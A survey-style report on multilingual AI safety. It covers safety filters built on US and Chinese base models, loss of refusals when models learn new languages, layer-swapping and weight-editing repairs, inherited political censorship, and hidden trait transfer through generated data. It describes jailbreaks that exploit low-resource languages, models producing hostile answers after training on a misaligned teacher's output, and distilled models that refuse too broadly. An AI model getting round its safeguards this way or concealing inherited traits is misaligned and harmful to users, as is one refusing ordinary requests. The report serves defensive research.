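The search found no safety study that uses an Arabic Falcon model as its base, though it could have missed work published in Arabic. Part of the reason is that Falcon gained Arabic support late. The Arabic safeguard dataset came out in 2024, before any Arabic Falcon existed. FanarGuard came out six months after Falcon Arabic, which people could not download at launch. Timing is a weaker explanation for why Abdelnasser and colleagues tested Falcon-H1R and not Falcon-H1 Arabic, since both models date from January 2026.

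Strong competitors probably matter more. TII says that Falcon-H1 Arabic beats the much larger Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on a leaderboard of Arabic tests. *State-of-the-Art Arabic Language Modeling with Sparse MoE Fine-Tuning and Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2026) compares Falcon with models that other teams have adapted to Arabic. On the same leaderboard, the 34B Falcon averaged 74.9, compared with 75.9 for an adapted Qwen2.5 72B and 80.2 for an adapted DeepSeek-R1. The unadapted DeepSeek-R1 averaged 73.6, slightly below Falcon. A group that has the resources to adapt a large Chinese model can get better Arabic than Falcon offers, but one that needs a smaller model may still prefer Falcon.

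Licence terms are a weaker explanation. FanarGuard builds on Gemma, which had its own conditions of use, so a custom licence evidently doesn't deter every team.

Teams in Qatar, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Egypt have all worked on Arabic safety, so a shortage of local safety researchers doesn't fit the evidence well either. But these teams often work on their own institution's model. The FanarGuard team works at the institution that makes Fanar, and people who built the Arabic safeguard dataset also work on Jais. Falcon seems to lack a similar group, and TII's own paper on Falcon Arabic includes only one safety test, which is multiple-choice.

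## Local safety tools built on US and Chinese models

A team that wants safer AI in its own language can download a strong American or Chinese model and fine-tune it on local safety data, instead of starting from a regional model. Google or Alibaba has already paid for the pretraining, and the result sometimes handles the local language better than a regional model. Regional institutes do this too. SEA-Guard and FanarGuard both have versions built on Google's ordinary Gemma.

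### Fine-tuning on a small budget

The team first collects examples of harmful and harmless text, or has a language model generate them. Native speakers check the wording and the labels. The team then trains the model, usually with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, with h rows and h columns, the adapted matrix is

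W_new = W + AB,

where A has h rows and r columns, B has r rows and h columns, and r is small. With h = 3,584 and r = 8, W contains about 12.8 million numbers, while A and B together contain 57,344, or less than half a percent. Training therefore needs much less memory. The developers of SEALGuard, a filter for Southeast Asian languages, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on two consumer graphics cards.

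Lemofouet and colleagues describe a method that edits a small subset of the weights in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 directly, without training. It lowered attack success in low-resource languages with little effect on reasoning.

Checking by native speakers is the step that projects most often reduce or skip. For *PolyGuard* (2025), Kumar, Jain and colleagues had three people rate each of 50 examples per language. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's safeguard model, mentions manual review of randomly chosen translations. For *LionGuard 2* (2025), Tan, Chua and colleagues in Singapore compared six language models with six human annotators and let the three best-matching models label the data. In *CultureGuard* (2025), Joshi, Paul and colleagues at NVIDIA say their method needs no human input. They inspected only a small subset by hand, although the review by Lemofouet and colleagues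 says native speakers validated the data. For *SEALGuard* (2025), Shan, Yang and colleagues relied on Google Translate, and Tasawong and colleagues point out that nobody verified the output.

| Tool | Base | Examples | Languages | Non-English text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard | Llama 3.1 8B | 387,000, including test data | 9 | Adapted to each culture, then machine-translated |
| SEALGuard | SeaLLM v3 7B | 14,800 for training | 10 | Machine-translated |
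| PolyGuard | Qwen2.5 or Ministral | 1.91 million | 17 | Mostly machine-translated, plus real chats |
| Qwen3Guard | Qwen3 | 1.19 million | 119 claimed | Partly machine-translated |
| LionGuard 2 | OpenAI text representations | 26,207 | 4 | Mixed-language Singaporean posts |

### What filters learn from translated data

CultureGuard tries to make translated data fit local cultures:

1. A language model separates English examples that refer to a particular culture from generic ones.
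2. Mistral's Mixtral rewrites the cultural examples for each target country, still in English. A request for jokes about Jews might become one for jokes about Sikhs in the Indian version. The team chose Mixtral partly because it doesn't refuse to rewrite harmful text.
3. Four models label the rewritten text. The team keeps it only if the majority label matches the original one.
4. Google Translate puts it into Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Japanese, Thai or Chinese.
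5. Software translates it back into English and discards it if the safety label has changed.

The table shows F1 scores. The first column averages eight measures from several multilingual benchmarks, and the other two cover the team's own test set.

| Filter | Average | Own test, prompts | Own test, responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's earlier English filter | 64.2 | 63.9 | 79.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 63.9 | 71.8 | 60.5 |
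| PolyGuard, Qwen version | 83.1 | 84.9 | 80.4 |
| CultureGuard, translation only | 81.7 | 84.8 | 85.5 |
| With cultural adaptation | 82.8 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| With added jailbreaks and final filtering | 84.2 | 85.2 | 85.5 |

Plain translation accounts for most of the improvement over the English filter, which has the same Llama base. Cultural adaptation added about one point on average and almost nothing on the team's own test. This may be because the third step discards any text whose safety label changes between cultures, and those are the examples that could teach a model about local norms.

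Test results still support fine-tuning a foreign model. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.6 on the test set's prompts and 78.5 on its responses. Afterwards it slightly outperformed the untuned 405-billion-parameter Llama. Some of that gain comes from learning NVIDIA's definitions of harm, which the larger model had never trained on. A local team can also use training data in other languages. In tests on 17 languages, prompt scores rose from 79.1 with two training languages to 84.3 with four, but only to 85.3 with twelve.

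SEALGuard caught 97% of harmful prompts, while Llama Guard 3 8B caught 49%. The headline result calls this a 48% improvement, but the difference is 48 percentage points, and the relative gain is close to 100%. Language explains only a small part of the gap, since Llama Guard's detection rate for ordinary unsafe prompts was only 9 points lower in the other languages than in English (50% versus 59%).

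Most of the rest probably comes from the match between SEALGuard's training and test data. Shan and colleagues took the harmless prompts from one English collection of everyday instructions and the ordinary unsafe prompts from another collection, then translated them all. A model trained on a sample of both can partly learn to tell the collections apart. Few of the harmless prompts sound dangerous, so SEALGuard's precision of 99% is weak evidence about false alarms in harder cases.

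SEALGuard's base model, SeaLLM, is only partly foreign. It specialises in Southeast Asian languages, but it appears to be adapted from a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2 7B, because the two have the same vocabulary size and number of layers. SEALGuard also covers Khmer and Lao, which SEA-Guard does not.

PolyGuard offers a cleaner comparison of bases because Kumar and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral's Ministral 8B on the same data. On their own benchmark, the Qwen version scored 87.1 on harmful requests and the Ministral version 86.0. On other multilingual tests, the two versions averaged 74.9 and 73.9. Choosing a Chinese or a European base made a difference of about one point. Size didn't matter much either, since a Qwen version with only half a billion parameters scored 83.8 on the harmful requests.

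PolyGuard did much worse on text that Thai speakers wrote themselves. The Qwen version caught 46% of toxic Thai tweets and the Ministral version caught 36%, while Aegis, an older American filter, caught 67%. The tweets' labels may not match PolyGuard's definition of harm, but a filter for Thai social media shouldn't miss half of the toxic tweets.

Qwen3Guard is described as supporting 119 languages, but Chinese and English make up almost half of its safety training data, and thirteen languages make up about 95%. For most of the 119, it relies on Qwen3's pretraining and on safety training in other languages. Indonesian has the fourth-largest share of the safety training data, yet in *OpenGuardrails* (2025) the 8B version scored 75.2 on toxic prompts in Indonesian, compared with 91.5 in English. Mistral reported much lower scores for the same model and dataset, so the gap between languages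 is more informative than the scores themselves.

Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe and lets the operator decide whether to block controversial text, which is useful for local work. That choice can matter more than model size. Counting controversial text as unsafe raised the 8B model's score on one English test from 76.0 to 91.4, but lowered it on another from 81.3 to 68.8. Alibaba's headline averages use the better-scoring setting for each test, an advantage a real service wouldn't have.

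The filter's categories include "politically sensitive topics", which the report defines as deliberately spreading false claims about governments, history or public figures. Qwen models labelled much of the training data, so how those models classify claims as false may have shaped the filter. Anyone using it on political speech should first test it on true but unwelcome statements.

### LionGuard 2: local data on a closed model

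GovTech, where most of the Singlish study's researchers worked, built LionGuard 2 with the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The tool sends each text to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model, which returns 3,072 numbers representing the text's meaning. A small classifier turns those numbers into scores for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and misconduct. GovTech published the classifier, but the OpenAI model is closed, so users have to send their text to OpenAI and LionGuard 2 depends on continued access to the model.

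LionGuard 2's classifier has 0.85 million parameters and can be retrained in under two minutes on an ordinary processor. It scored 88.1 on RabakBench, a Singlish benchmark, compared with 69.6 for the best commercial rival and 60.6 for Llama Guard 4. The same four people wrote the LionGuard 2 paper and RabakBench, and they used the same categories of harm in both, which favours their own tool. In Tamil, LionGuard 2 scored 66.6, below Llama Guard 4's 73.0.

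The Singaporean comments were the most useful training data. The classifier averaged 80.3 when trained on them alone, 45.3 when trained on public English datasets alone, and 81.5 when trained on both.

A downloadable model could have done the same job. In a pilot, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 8B with LoRA on about 31,000 Singlish sentences. It scored 89.8 on the Singlish part of RabakBench, compared with 85.8 for the OpenAI-based classifier in the same pilot. The two were about equal on the team's own test set. Training the Llama version took 16 hours on a data-centre GPU. The team judged the OpenAI-based classifier the better trade-off, which made sense for a government service that expects to retrain often. The Llama version is probably the better choice for a researcher who needs others to be able to repeat an experiment in five years.

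GovTech Singapore has since reduced the dependence somewhat. According to its *LionGuard* page, version 2.1 uses a hosted Google model instead, and a "lite" version uses Google's EmbeddingGemma, which anyone can download and run.

### Two findings about translation

Tan and colleagues also tried translating their Singlish training posts into Malay and Tamil with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. Scores on three Tamil tests fell from 50.9 to 23.1, from 45.6 to 36.5 and from 30.0 to 23.1. The released version, which uses no translated text, scored between 64 and 72 on the same tests.

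*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a paper from Meta, compares two ways to find toxic posts in 17 languages: classifying the original text, or translating it into English and using an English classifier. Translation worked better in 13 of 16 languages when the original-language classifier had trained on a different kind of text, but in only three of seven when it had trained on matching data.

In six of seven low-resource languages, translation plus an English classifier beat Llama 3.1 8B acting as a judge. Compared with a multilingual classifier, translation helped more in languages with plenty of text and good translation software. Lemofouet and colleagues summarise the study as showing that translation beats multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages, which is a broader claim than these results support.

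Both findings can hold because the two teams used translation for different purposes. Meta translated incoming posts into English, which has the best classifiers, so a bad translation affected the result for only one post. Tan and colleagues translated Singlish slang into Tamil for training data, and they suspect that gpt-4o-mini missed the meaning of some insults or made them milder. If an insult became an ordinary sentence but kept its "harmful" label, training on it introduced an error that affected how the classifier judged all later text.

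The alternatives also differed between the two studies. Tan and colleagues already had real local posts, so adding poor translations diluted good data. Meta's result mostly concerns people who have no suitable data. Together, the findings support using real local examples where they exist and translating into English otherwise.

CultureGuard and PolyGuard show that translated training data can also work. Their developers translated mainly standard English rather than Singlish slang, used dedicated translation systems and had far more examples. But much of their testing also used translated text, and PolyGuard's poor result on Thai tweets suggests that such tests overstate how well the tools work.

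Translating text into English for safety classification has its own problems. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translation can distort meaning, especially in dialects and mixed-language text, which are common online. An English classifier is also unlikely to flag a coded insult that is translated literally as the name of a fruit. A safety-trained model may refuse to translate toxic text at all, as Llama 3.1 8B did with some of Meta's toxic posts. Fine-tuning the model for translation sharply reduced refusals but sometimes made toxicity detection less accurate in low-resource languages.

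### African languages

Building local safety tools on US and Chinese models is hard for African languages, because these models handle many of the languages poorly and there are few regional models to use instead. For example, when Inuwa-Dutse asked gpt-oss-20b about insecticide and rat poison in Hausa, its answers revealed a gap in vocabulary that safety training alone couldn't fix.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo et al., 2026) tested 15 American and Chinese models in ten African languages. The test was built from English questions by 155 African professionals, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, whom a Google project had recruited in six countries. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond in the writer's country. For each set of rules, other models wrote one conversation that followed them and one that broke them,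 and Google Translate produced the African-language versions. The tested models had to identify the violations.

The table gives F1 scores. In the middle column, only the conversation is in an African language.

| Model | All in English | African conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 671B | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
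| gpt-oss 20B | 98.5 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

About half of the conversations break a rule, so a filter that flagged everything would score about 67. In the African languages, the last four filters did little or no better than that. The test puts them at a disadvantage because it uses new rules, and they were trained on fixed lists of harms. General chat models and gpt-oss-safeguard, which accepts written rules, suit the task better.

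These results suggest a cheap option for a group in Accra or Kampala, which is to write its rules in English and have a general model such as Llama 3.3 apply them to conversations in the local language. Llama scored 11 points higher this way than when the rules were translated too. Some of the difference must come from bad translations, even though Abdullahi and colleagues removed the worst ones. Igbo translations of the rules averaged 43 out of 100 on an automatic quality score, and 98 of 388 Igbo test items passed the filter.

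Results also varied by language. When everything was translated, models misjudged 24% of the Swahili conversations and 42% of the Luganda ones. They misjudged 44% of the Nyanja conversations, but there were only 39 of those. Four volunteers each checked 20 translations in a different language, and nobody checked the other six languages.

Abdullahi and colleagues did not test any model built or adapted for African languages, so it is unknown whether one such as AfriqueQwen would do better. They prepared about 15,000 African-language training examples, and fine-tuning Llama or Qwen on these would be an obvious next step, though they applied the automatic quality filter only to the test data.

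### Indian languages

Indian languages have far more speakers than most of those in UbuntuGuard, but models are still less safe in the ones with less digital text. Lemofouet and colleagues report this finding from IndicJR (2026), a jailbreak benchmark by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri covering 12 languages of the region. IndicJR also found that requiring answers in a fixed format increased refusals without preventing jailbreaks.

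Hindi has received the most direct work. Joshi and colleagues found that open chat models generally gave their least safe answers in Hindi and Japanese, but safety varied considerably by base model. Averaged over the eight non-English languages, Gemma 2 9B responded safely to 95% of harmful prompts, about the same as in English, while a small NVIDIA model dropped from 97% in English to 67%. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a separate Hindi project that used Llama 3.1 405B to translate examples of better and worse answers. A model trained on 40,000 quality-filtered examples did at least as well as one trained on 200,000 unfiltered ones, which suggests that a team with little money may do better to spend it on checking examples than on producing more of them.

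India has its own model developers, including Sarvam, but a search found no safety tool or study that builds on Sarvam's models. The closest was a remark by Tan and colleagues, who tried sarvam-m as a source of text representations for LionGuard 2. They found that it did poorly on Tamil, as did every other model they tried, but published no score for it. Sarvam-m is mainly a chat model, so this is little evidence of how well it would refuse harmful requests in Tamil.

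Indian researchers can easily find foreign models, even through official channels. AIKosh, the Indian government's AI repository, lists Google's DiffusionGemma, an open-weight model built on Gemma 4.

### Licences, size and cost in 2026

Local teams can still choose among open-weight models from Google, OpenAI and NVIDIA in the US and from Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Meta's position has weakened. The 2026 comparisons above include Llama 3.1 and 3.3, both from 2024, alongside newer models from Google and Alibaba.

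Meta's licence is also the most awkward of the major ones. Anyone who releases a model built from Llama or trained on its output must put "Llama" at the start of the model's name, which is why CultureGuard's official name is Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3. The rule about output matters for safety data because many teams use Llama to write or label examples.

Meta doesn't license the multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, to people who live in the European Union or companies based there. All the main Llama 4 models are multimodal, so researchers in the EU can't legally fine-tune them, though they may use products that contain them. The restriction doesn't apply to the text-only Llama 3.1 and 3.3 models, or to researchers in Switzerland, which is outside the EU.

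Gpt-oss, Qwen3Guard and Gemma 4 avoid these problems because they use the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. But a licence on the weights doesn't settle the status of the training data. Joshi and colleagues warn that PolyGuard's use of GPT-4o to label examples may complicate commercial use.

Model size determines most of the running cost. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 0.6B Qwen3Guard take up about 1.2 GB and fit on almost any laptop. An 8B model takes up 16 GB and needs a good graphics card, while Gemma 4 31B takes up about 62 GB. Compressing Gemma to half a byte per parameter would reduce that to about 16 GB, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. DeepSeek 3.1 did best on the fully translated African test but needs a multi-GPU server, which puts it out of reach for most university groups.

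Fine-tuning a small filter costs little. At an assumed GPU price of $2 an hour, GovTech's 16-hour Llama Guard run would cost $32. Paying native speakers to write and check several thousand examples would cost far more, whichever model the team chose.

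## What a model adapted to a new language loses and inherits

Most regional models are adapted from an American or Chinese model. Training the original model on a new language can weaken its refusals, even when the new text is harmless. The adapted model may also keep behaviors that its new developer never chose, such as avoiding questions about Chinese politics.

### Losing refusals while learning a language

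Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *Tongue-Tied*, trained Meta's Llama 3 Instruct on three languages that were new to it: Newari, which a small population in Nepal speaks, and two artificial languages, one derived from Newari and one from English. The training data was a translated copy of Alpaca, a set of 52,000 ordinary instructions with answers. Some versions also included translations between English and the new language. The researchers then sent each model harmful requests and had GPT-4o judge the answers.

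| Language learned | Unsafe answers, asked in English | Unsafe answers, asked in the new language |
|---|---|---|
| Newari | 32% | 44% |
| Newari, with translation pairs | 44% | 49% |
| Artificial, from Newari | 28% | 65% |
| Same, with translation pairs | 42% | 67% |
| Artificial, from English | 32% | 59% |

The paper gives no results for Llama before this training, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The English column is a better guide to it than the new-language results, because Llama couldn't understand the new languages before the training. In another study, Llama 3.1, a slightly newer model without this training, answered about 10% of a different set of English prompts unsafely, so the 28–44% in the English column probably reflects a real loss.

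It is less clear that the new language caused the weaker refusals. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning on harmless English examples also weakens refusals, perhaps because the examples teach a model to comply with everything. Upadhayay and Behzadan didn't train a comparison model on Alpaca in English, which would have separated the effect of the new language from the effect of fine-tuning.

Another of their results suggests that some failures come from gaps in the original refusal training, not from losses during adaptation. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now long out of date, gave unsafe answers to 57% of requests in an artificial language that it had learned only from examples in the prompt. Its weights hadn't changed, so its refusal training had probably never covered requests like these.

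To look for a cause, the researchers estimated which words the Llama models favoured at each of their 32 layers. From about layer 25, English words kept more probability in safe answers than in unsafe ones. Upadhayay and Behzadan conclude that refusals depend on English, and that a model trained to write in another language bypasses them. This is only a correlation, and models trained with translation pairs don't fit it, since they gave more weight to English but also gave more unsafe answers. The researchers suggest that the pairs helped these models draw on what they knew in English.

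Shin and Hwang (2026) provide the missing comparison in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions in each of four languages, then tested them on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in many languages. The table gives the percentage of answers rated unsafe by two judges, Gemma 3 27B and then Qwen3Guard. The last column shows results after the repair described below.

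| Model and language | Before | After language training | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Korean | 37.8 / 36.1 | 57.9 / 54.8 | 12.8 / 11.8 |
| Llama, Bengali | 42.8 / 36.6 | 50.0 / 36.9 | 31.2 / 24.8 |
| Llama, Swahili | 55.9 / 14.7 | 58.5 / 17.8 | 48.8 / 13.6 |
| Llama, Telugu | 47.4 / 42.8 | 49.3 / 41.8 | 32.6 / 24.5 |
| Qwen, Korean | 10.7 / 11.0 | 44.6 / 40.1 | 6.4 / 6.8 |
| Qwen, Bengali | 32.0 / 17.0 | 36.8 / 20.1 | 26.3 / 15.7 |
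| Qwen, Swahili | 72.9 / 27.2 | 73.4 / 27.9 | 74.3 / 29.9 |
| Qwen, Telugu | 50.0 / 33.5 | 52.8 / 41.2 | 45.5 / 33.7 |

Language training clearly made both models less safe in Korean, but the changes in the other languages were mostly small. For Llama, part of the reason is that the researchers adjusted its weights in steps at least six times larger for Korean than for the other languages. Step size doesn't explain the difference for Qwen, which was trained with the same step size in Korean, Bengali and Telugu. Qwen was much safer in Korean before the training, so its safety could fall further there. The training examples also came from different datasets, some of which may have reduced safety more than others.

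The Swahili figures are hard to trust because the judges disagree so much. Another team found that Qwen3 8B answered 87% of Swahili prompts with unnatural or irrelevant text. Judges that treat such text differently could disagree by this much.

### Copying layers from a safer model

Shin and Hwang's repair needs two fine-tuned copies of the same original model. One has learned the local language. The other has trained on 2,000 English examples of safe behaviour. The repair combines them without further training:

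1. For each layer l, measure how far each copy has moved from the original, relative to the size of the original weights: ‖θ_copy,l − θ_original,l‖ / ‖θ_original,l‖.
2. Divide each result by the copy's total across all layers. This gives the share of the copy's overall change that happened in that layer.
3. If the layer accounts for a clearly larger share of the safety copy's change, use the safety copy's layer. If it accounts for a clearly larger share of the language copy's change, use that one.
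4. If the shares are nearly equal, average the two layers.

The method assumes that the layers a task changed most matter most for that task, without checking what those layers do. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes the selection as based on the model's internal activity, but the selection uses only the weights.

With Gemma as the judge, the repair lowered the average rate of unsafe answers from 53.9% to 31.4% for Llama and from 51.9% to 38.1% for Qwen. Both rates are lower than before the language training, and the repaired models performed about as well as the language copies on general tests. An older version of the method, which swaps a fixed set of layers, reached 31.5% and 40.0%, so choosing layers automatically added little by this measure.

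The safety copy limits what the repair can do. For Llama, 2,000 English examples alone reduced unsafe answers across the four other languages from 46.0% to 24.2%. For Qwen, they cut unsafe answers in English from 21.9% to 1.9% but had almost no effect in the other languages (41.4% to 41.3%). A developer should therefore test the safety copy in the local language before combining anything.

Prevention is simpler than swapping because it requires only one training run, but it preserves less safety. When Shin and Hwang mixed the safety examples into the language training, an average of 38.7% of Llama's answers and 42.7% of Qwen's were unsafe, compared with 53.9% and 51.9% without the examples.

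These experiments used far less training than most regional models receive. Continued pretraining on billions of tokens changes a model much more than training on 80,000 examples does, so the model's layers may no longer be compatible with those of a safety copy.

### Editing a small set of weights

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) edited a model's weights directly instead of combining two copies. They first looked for "safety neurons", units that respond very differently to harmful and harmless prompts. The safety neurons for well-resourced languages overlapped considerably, while those for low-resource languages overlapped less with English and with each other. Strengthening the English neurons made several languages safer, but helped less where the overlap was small.

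Their method therefore changes how the model processes harmful prompts in other languages, so that its internal activity looks more like its activity on the English versions. If W holds the weights leading into the safety neurons, the method finds a change ΔW that minimises

‖X_harm ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_safe ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖².

X_harm contains the model's internal signals for harmful prompts in the other languages, and D is the gap between the current activity of the safety neurons and the English target. The first term closes that gap. The second penalises any effect on harmless prompts, whose signals are in X_safe, and the third keeps the change small. The researchers also restrict ΔW to be low-rank. A single calculation then gives the best solution, with no training run.

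They tested the edited models on 313 harmful prompts in each language, with Qwen3Guard as the judge. The table shows the number of unsafe answers before and after editing.

| Language | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 6 → 4 | 16 → 3 |
| Japanese | 79 → 34 | 39 → 9 |
| Bengali | 110 → 65 | 98 → 60 |
| Hebrew | 39 → 46 | 48 → 24 |

The edit helped in most languages but made Llama slightly worse in Hebrew, and both models still answered about a fifth of the Bengali prompts unsafely. Combining the edit with MPO, a training method that carries safety preferences from English into other languages, reduced Qwen's unsafe Bengali answers to 11, compared with 25 for MPO alone. Both models' scores on school maths and general knowledge barely changed.

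The method's results depend heavily on the example prompts. With one poor choice of harmless examples, a smaller Llama answered 69% of the harmful prompts unsafely and got almost every maths problem wrong.

Liang and colleagues tested their method on ordinary multilingual models, not on models that had lost safety through local training. It could plausibly repair an adapted model too, since it needs only the weights and some example prompts.

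### Learning refusals from a stronger model

A local team can also ask a safer model to answer harmful prompts and train its own model to imitate the answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, using OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. They used LoRA to fine-tune three open models on its answers to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. o1-mini answered only 3.1% of the MultiJail test prompts unsafely.

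| Model | Unsafe before | Trained on all answers | Trained on simple refusals only | Maths score, before → simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4 → 61.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6 → 55.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1 → 87.7 |

Training on all the answers made every model less safe in this run. Gemma's share of unsafe answers rose the most, by 16.6 percentage points, and averaged 19.7% over several runs. Llama's small increase was not statistically significant. Larger models also got worse, by 6.8 points for Gemma 3 12B but only 0.9 for Qwen3 14B.

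The problem seems to come from the answers written by the teacher, o1-mini. About 57% were plain refusals, but another model classed 33% as "boundary" answers, which engage carefully with a sensitive subject, such as controversial history or a role-play request, without giving harmful help. A small model can learn from these to engage with dangerous requests without learning what help to withhold.

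Training only on the simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than their original versions, though Gemma remained less safe than its original. This filtering also shrank the training set, which could have reduced forgetting. But shorter training and smaller adjustments on the full set had not clearly improved safety, so the content of the answers probably mattered more than their number.

Improving refusals also lowered all three models' maths scores by 4 to 9 points, even with filtering. Zhang and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts and didn't report refusals of harmless ones, so their safer models may simply refuse more requests of all kinds. The multilingual recipe from ETH Zurich also included harmless requests with helpful answers, and it caused little extra over-refusal in a similar Llama. A local team should probably copy that mix and leave out the teacher's most nuanced answers.

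### Do Qwen's political refusals survive local training?

 

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared ten models from China, the United States and the open-weight community on requests that differed only in the country involved. The Chinese models refused requests about China much more often than requests about foreign or fictional countries. Calls for collective action drew more refusals than other requests, even when the action was peaceful and supported the government. Open-weight models showed the same gap. The paper argues that limits stored in a model's weights carry over to every later version, but it doesn't test adapted models.

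The most direct evidence comes from *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025), which examined Chinese models that Japanese companies had retrained and found that some still gave answers in line with Chinese political orthodoxy. Ito and Takaguchi call it an early assessment, and they report this only for some models, which implies that it isn't inevitable. A brief search found no similar test of the Qwen-based SEA-LION models, or of Qwen and DeepSeek models adapted to Arabic or African languages.

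Training on a Chinese model's answers can also pass on its refusals. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of more than 10,000 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored, found that the censorship carried over imperfectly to models trained to imitate R1.

Whether a developer starts from the pretrained or the chat version of a model may matter a good deal. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained the pretrained version of Qwen2.5 to match the chat version's internal activity on harmless text, then looked for subjects on which the two still differed. They differed most on politically sensitive Chinese subjects. The same procedure on Llama 2 showed no such difference, so the paper traces the behaviour to Qwen's post-training. A regional developer who starts from the pretrained version might therefore avoid many of the refusals. Political framings could remain, because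 Chinese web text is already censored before any model learns from it.

Tests for inherited refusals can give different results in different languages. Willison (2024) reports Leonard Lin's finding that Qwen 2 refused over 80% less often in Chinese than in English on the same questions. But fewer refusals don't necessarily mean franker answers, because in the ten-model comparison, responses in Chinese shifted from refusing towards changing the subject. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral all refused questions about political figures most often in Arabic, though some of those "refusals" were only statements that the model didn't recognise the person.

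Results for one release may not hold for the next. *China's Global AI Firewall* (China Media Project, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's V3 gave complete answers to 52% of sensitive questions in Chinese, while R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, did so for 30%.

Local developers can add their own restrictions. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* refers to cases in India, Malaysia and the UAE in which local adaptation of Chinese models censored human rights content or promoted narrower definitions of rights. To tell inherited restrictions from new ones, a researcher has to ask the original and the adapted model the same questions in the same language.

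### American assumptions are harder to spot

If a model built on Llama or Gemma assumes American law or American ideas about free speech, the assumption may be harder to notice than a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square, because the answer can look like ordinary advice.

Such assumptions enter a model most clearly through safety data. CultureGuard's filtering, for instance, drops examples whose safety label changes between cultures, so a model trained on its Thai data learns largely American boundaries between safe and unsafe content.

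Local training can supply some of what a model lacks, as SEA-LION version 3's safer answers about local taboos suggest. But those results don't show whether a model's failures come from American values or from ignorance. Although Lemofouet and colleagues count gpt-oss's mistakes about poisons in Hausa as a cultural harm, those mistakes could also have either cause.

A better test would use questions on which American and local rules differ, such as what counts as defamation or when a person becomes an adult. Researchers could ask a model these questions before and after local training and count how often it applies the American rule without being told to.

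### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Removing political content from training data may not be enough if another model wrote the data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that didn't fit the number format and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the preference had no such effect.

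Harmful traits passed on in the same way. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also made it give hostile or dangerous answers on other subjects. Students trained on number sequences it generated gave such answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the comparison models. For students trained on its correct, filtered solutions to maths problems, the rate was about 8%.

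The effect requires the teacher and student to share a starting model, or to start from models that behave almost identically. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly have the same starting point, passed traits to each other, while other mismatched pairs generally did not. Cloud and colleagues also prove a mathematical result that helps explain this. Suppose two models start with the same weights and training moves the teacher's weights by a small step Δ_T. If the student then takes a small step Δ_S towards imitating the teacher's output on any subject,

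Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0.

The student's weights never move against the teacher's change, and they almost always move partly in the same direction. If the student and teacher start from different weights, the same adjustment has a different effect in each model, and this result is no longer guaranteed.

It is still unclear how general the effect is. The effect was less consistent in open Qwen and Gemma models than in OpenAI's. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that it comes from training with LoRA. If that is right, small local teams are more exposed than large companies because they rely on LoRA more. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, so testing only for the original trait could miss some of the transfer.

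A team building a regional model might start from Qwen's pretrained version to avoid the chat version's political refusals, then use that chat version to write the training examples. Because the two versions share a starting point, the examples could bring back some of those refusals even if none of them mentions politics. No study cited here tests this for political refusals. Using a teacher from another model family should greatly reduce the risk, although the new model can still learn any bias visible in the teacher's text.

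### Does training from scratch avoid these problems?

Training from scratch avoids some of these problems. A new model has no earlier safety training to lose, and its starting weights differ from those of any foreign teacher, so hidden transmission of the teacher's traits should be rare. The advantage fades once the developer starts updating the model. Xu and colleagues made Apertus 1.5 by training Apertus 1.0 on trillions more tokens, which could erode earlier refusals just as adapting a foreign model can.

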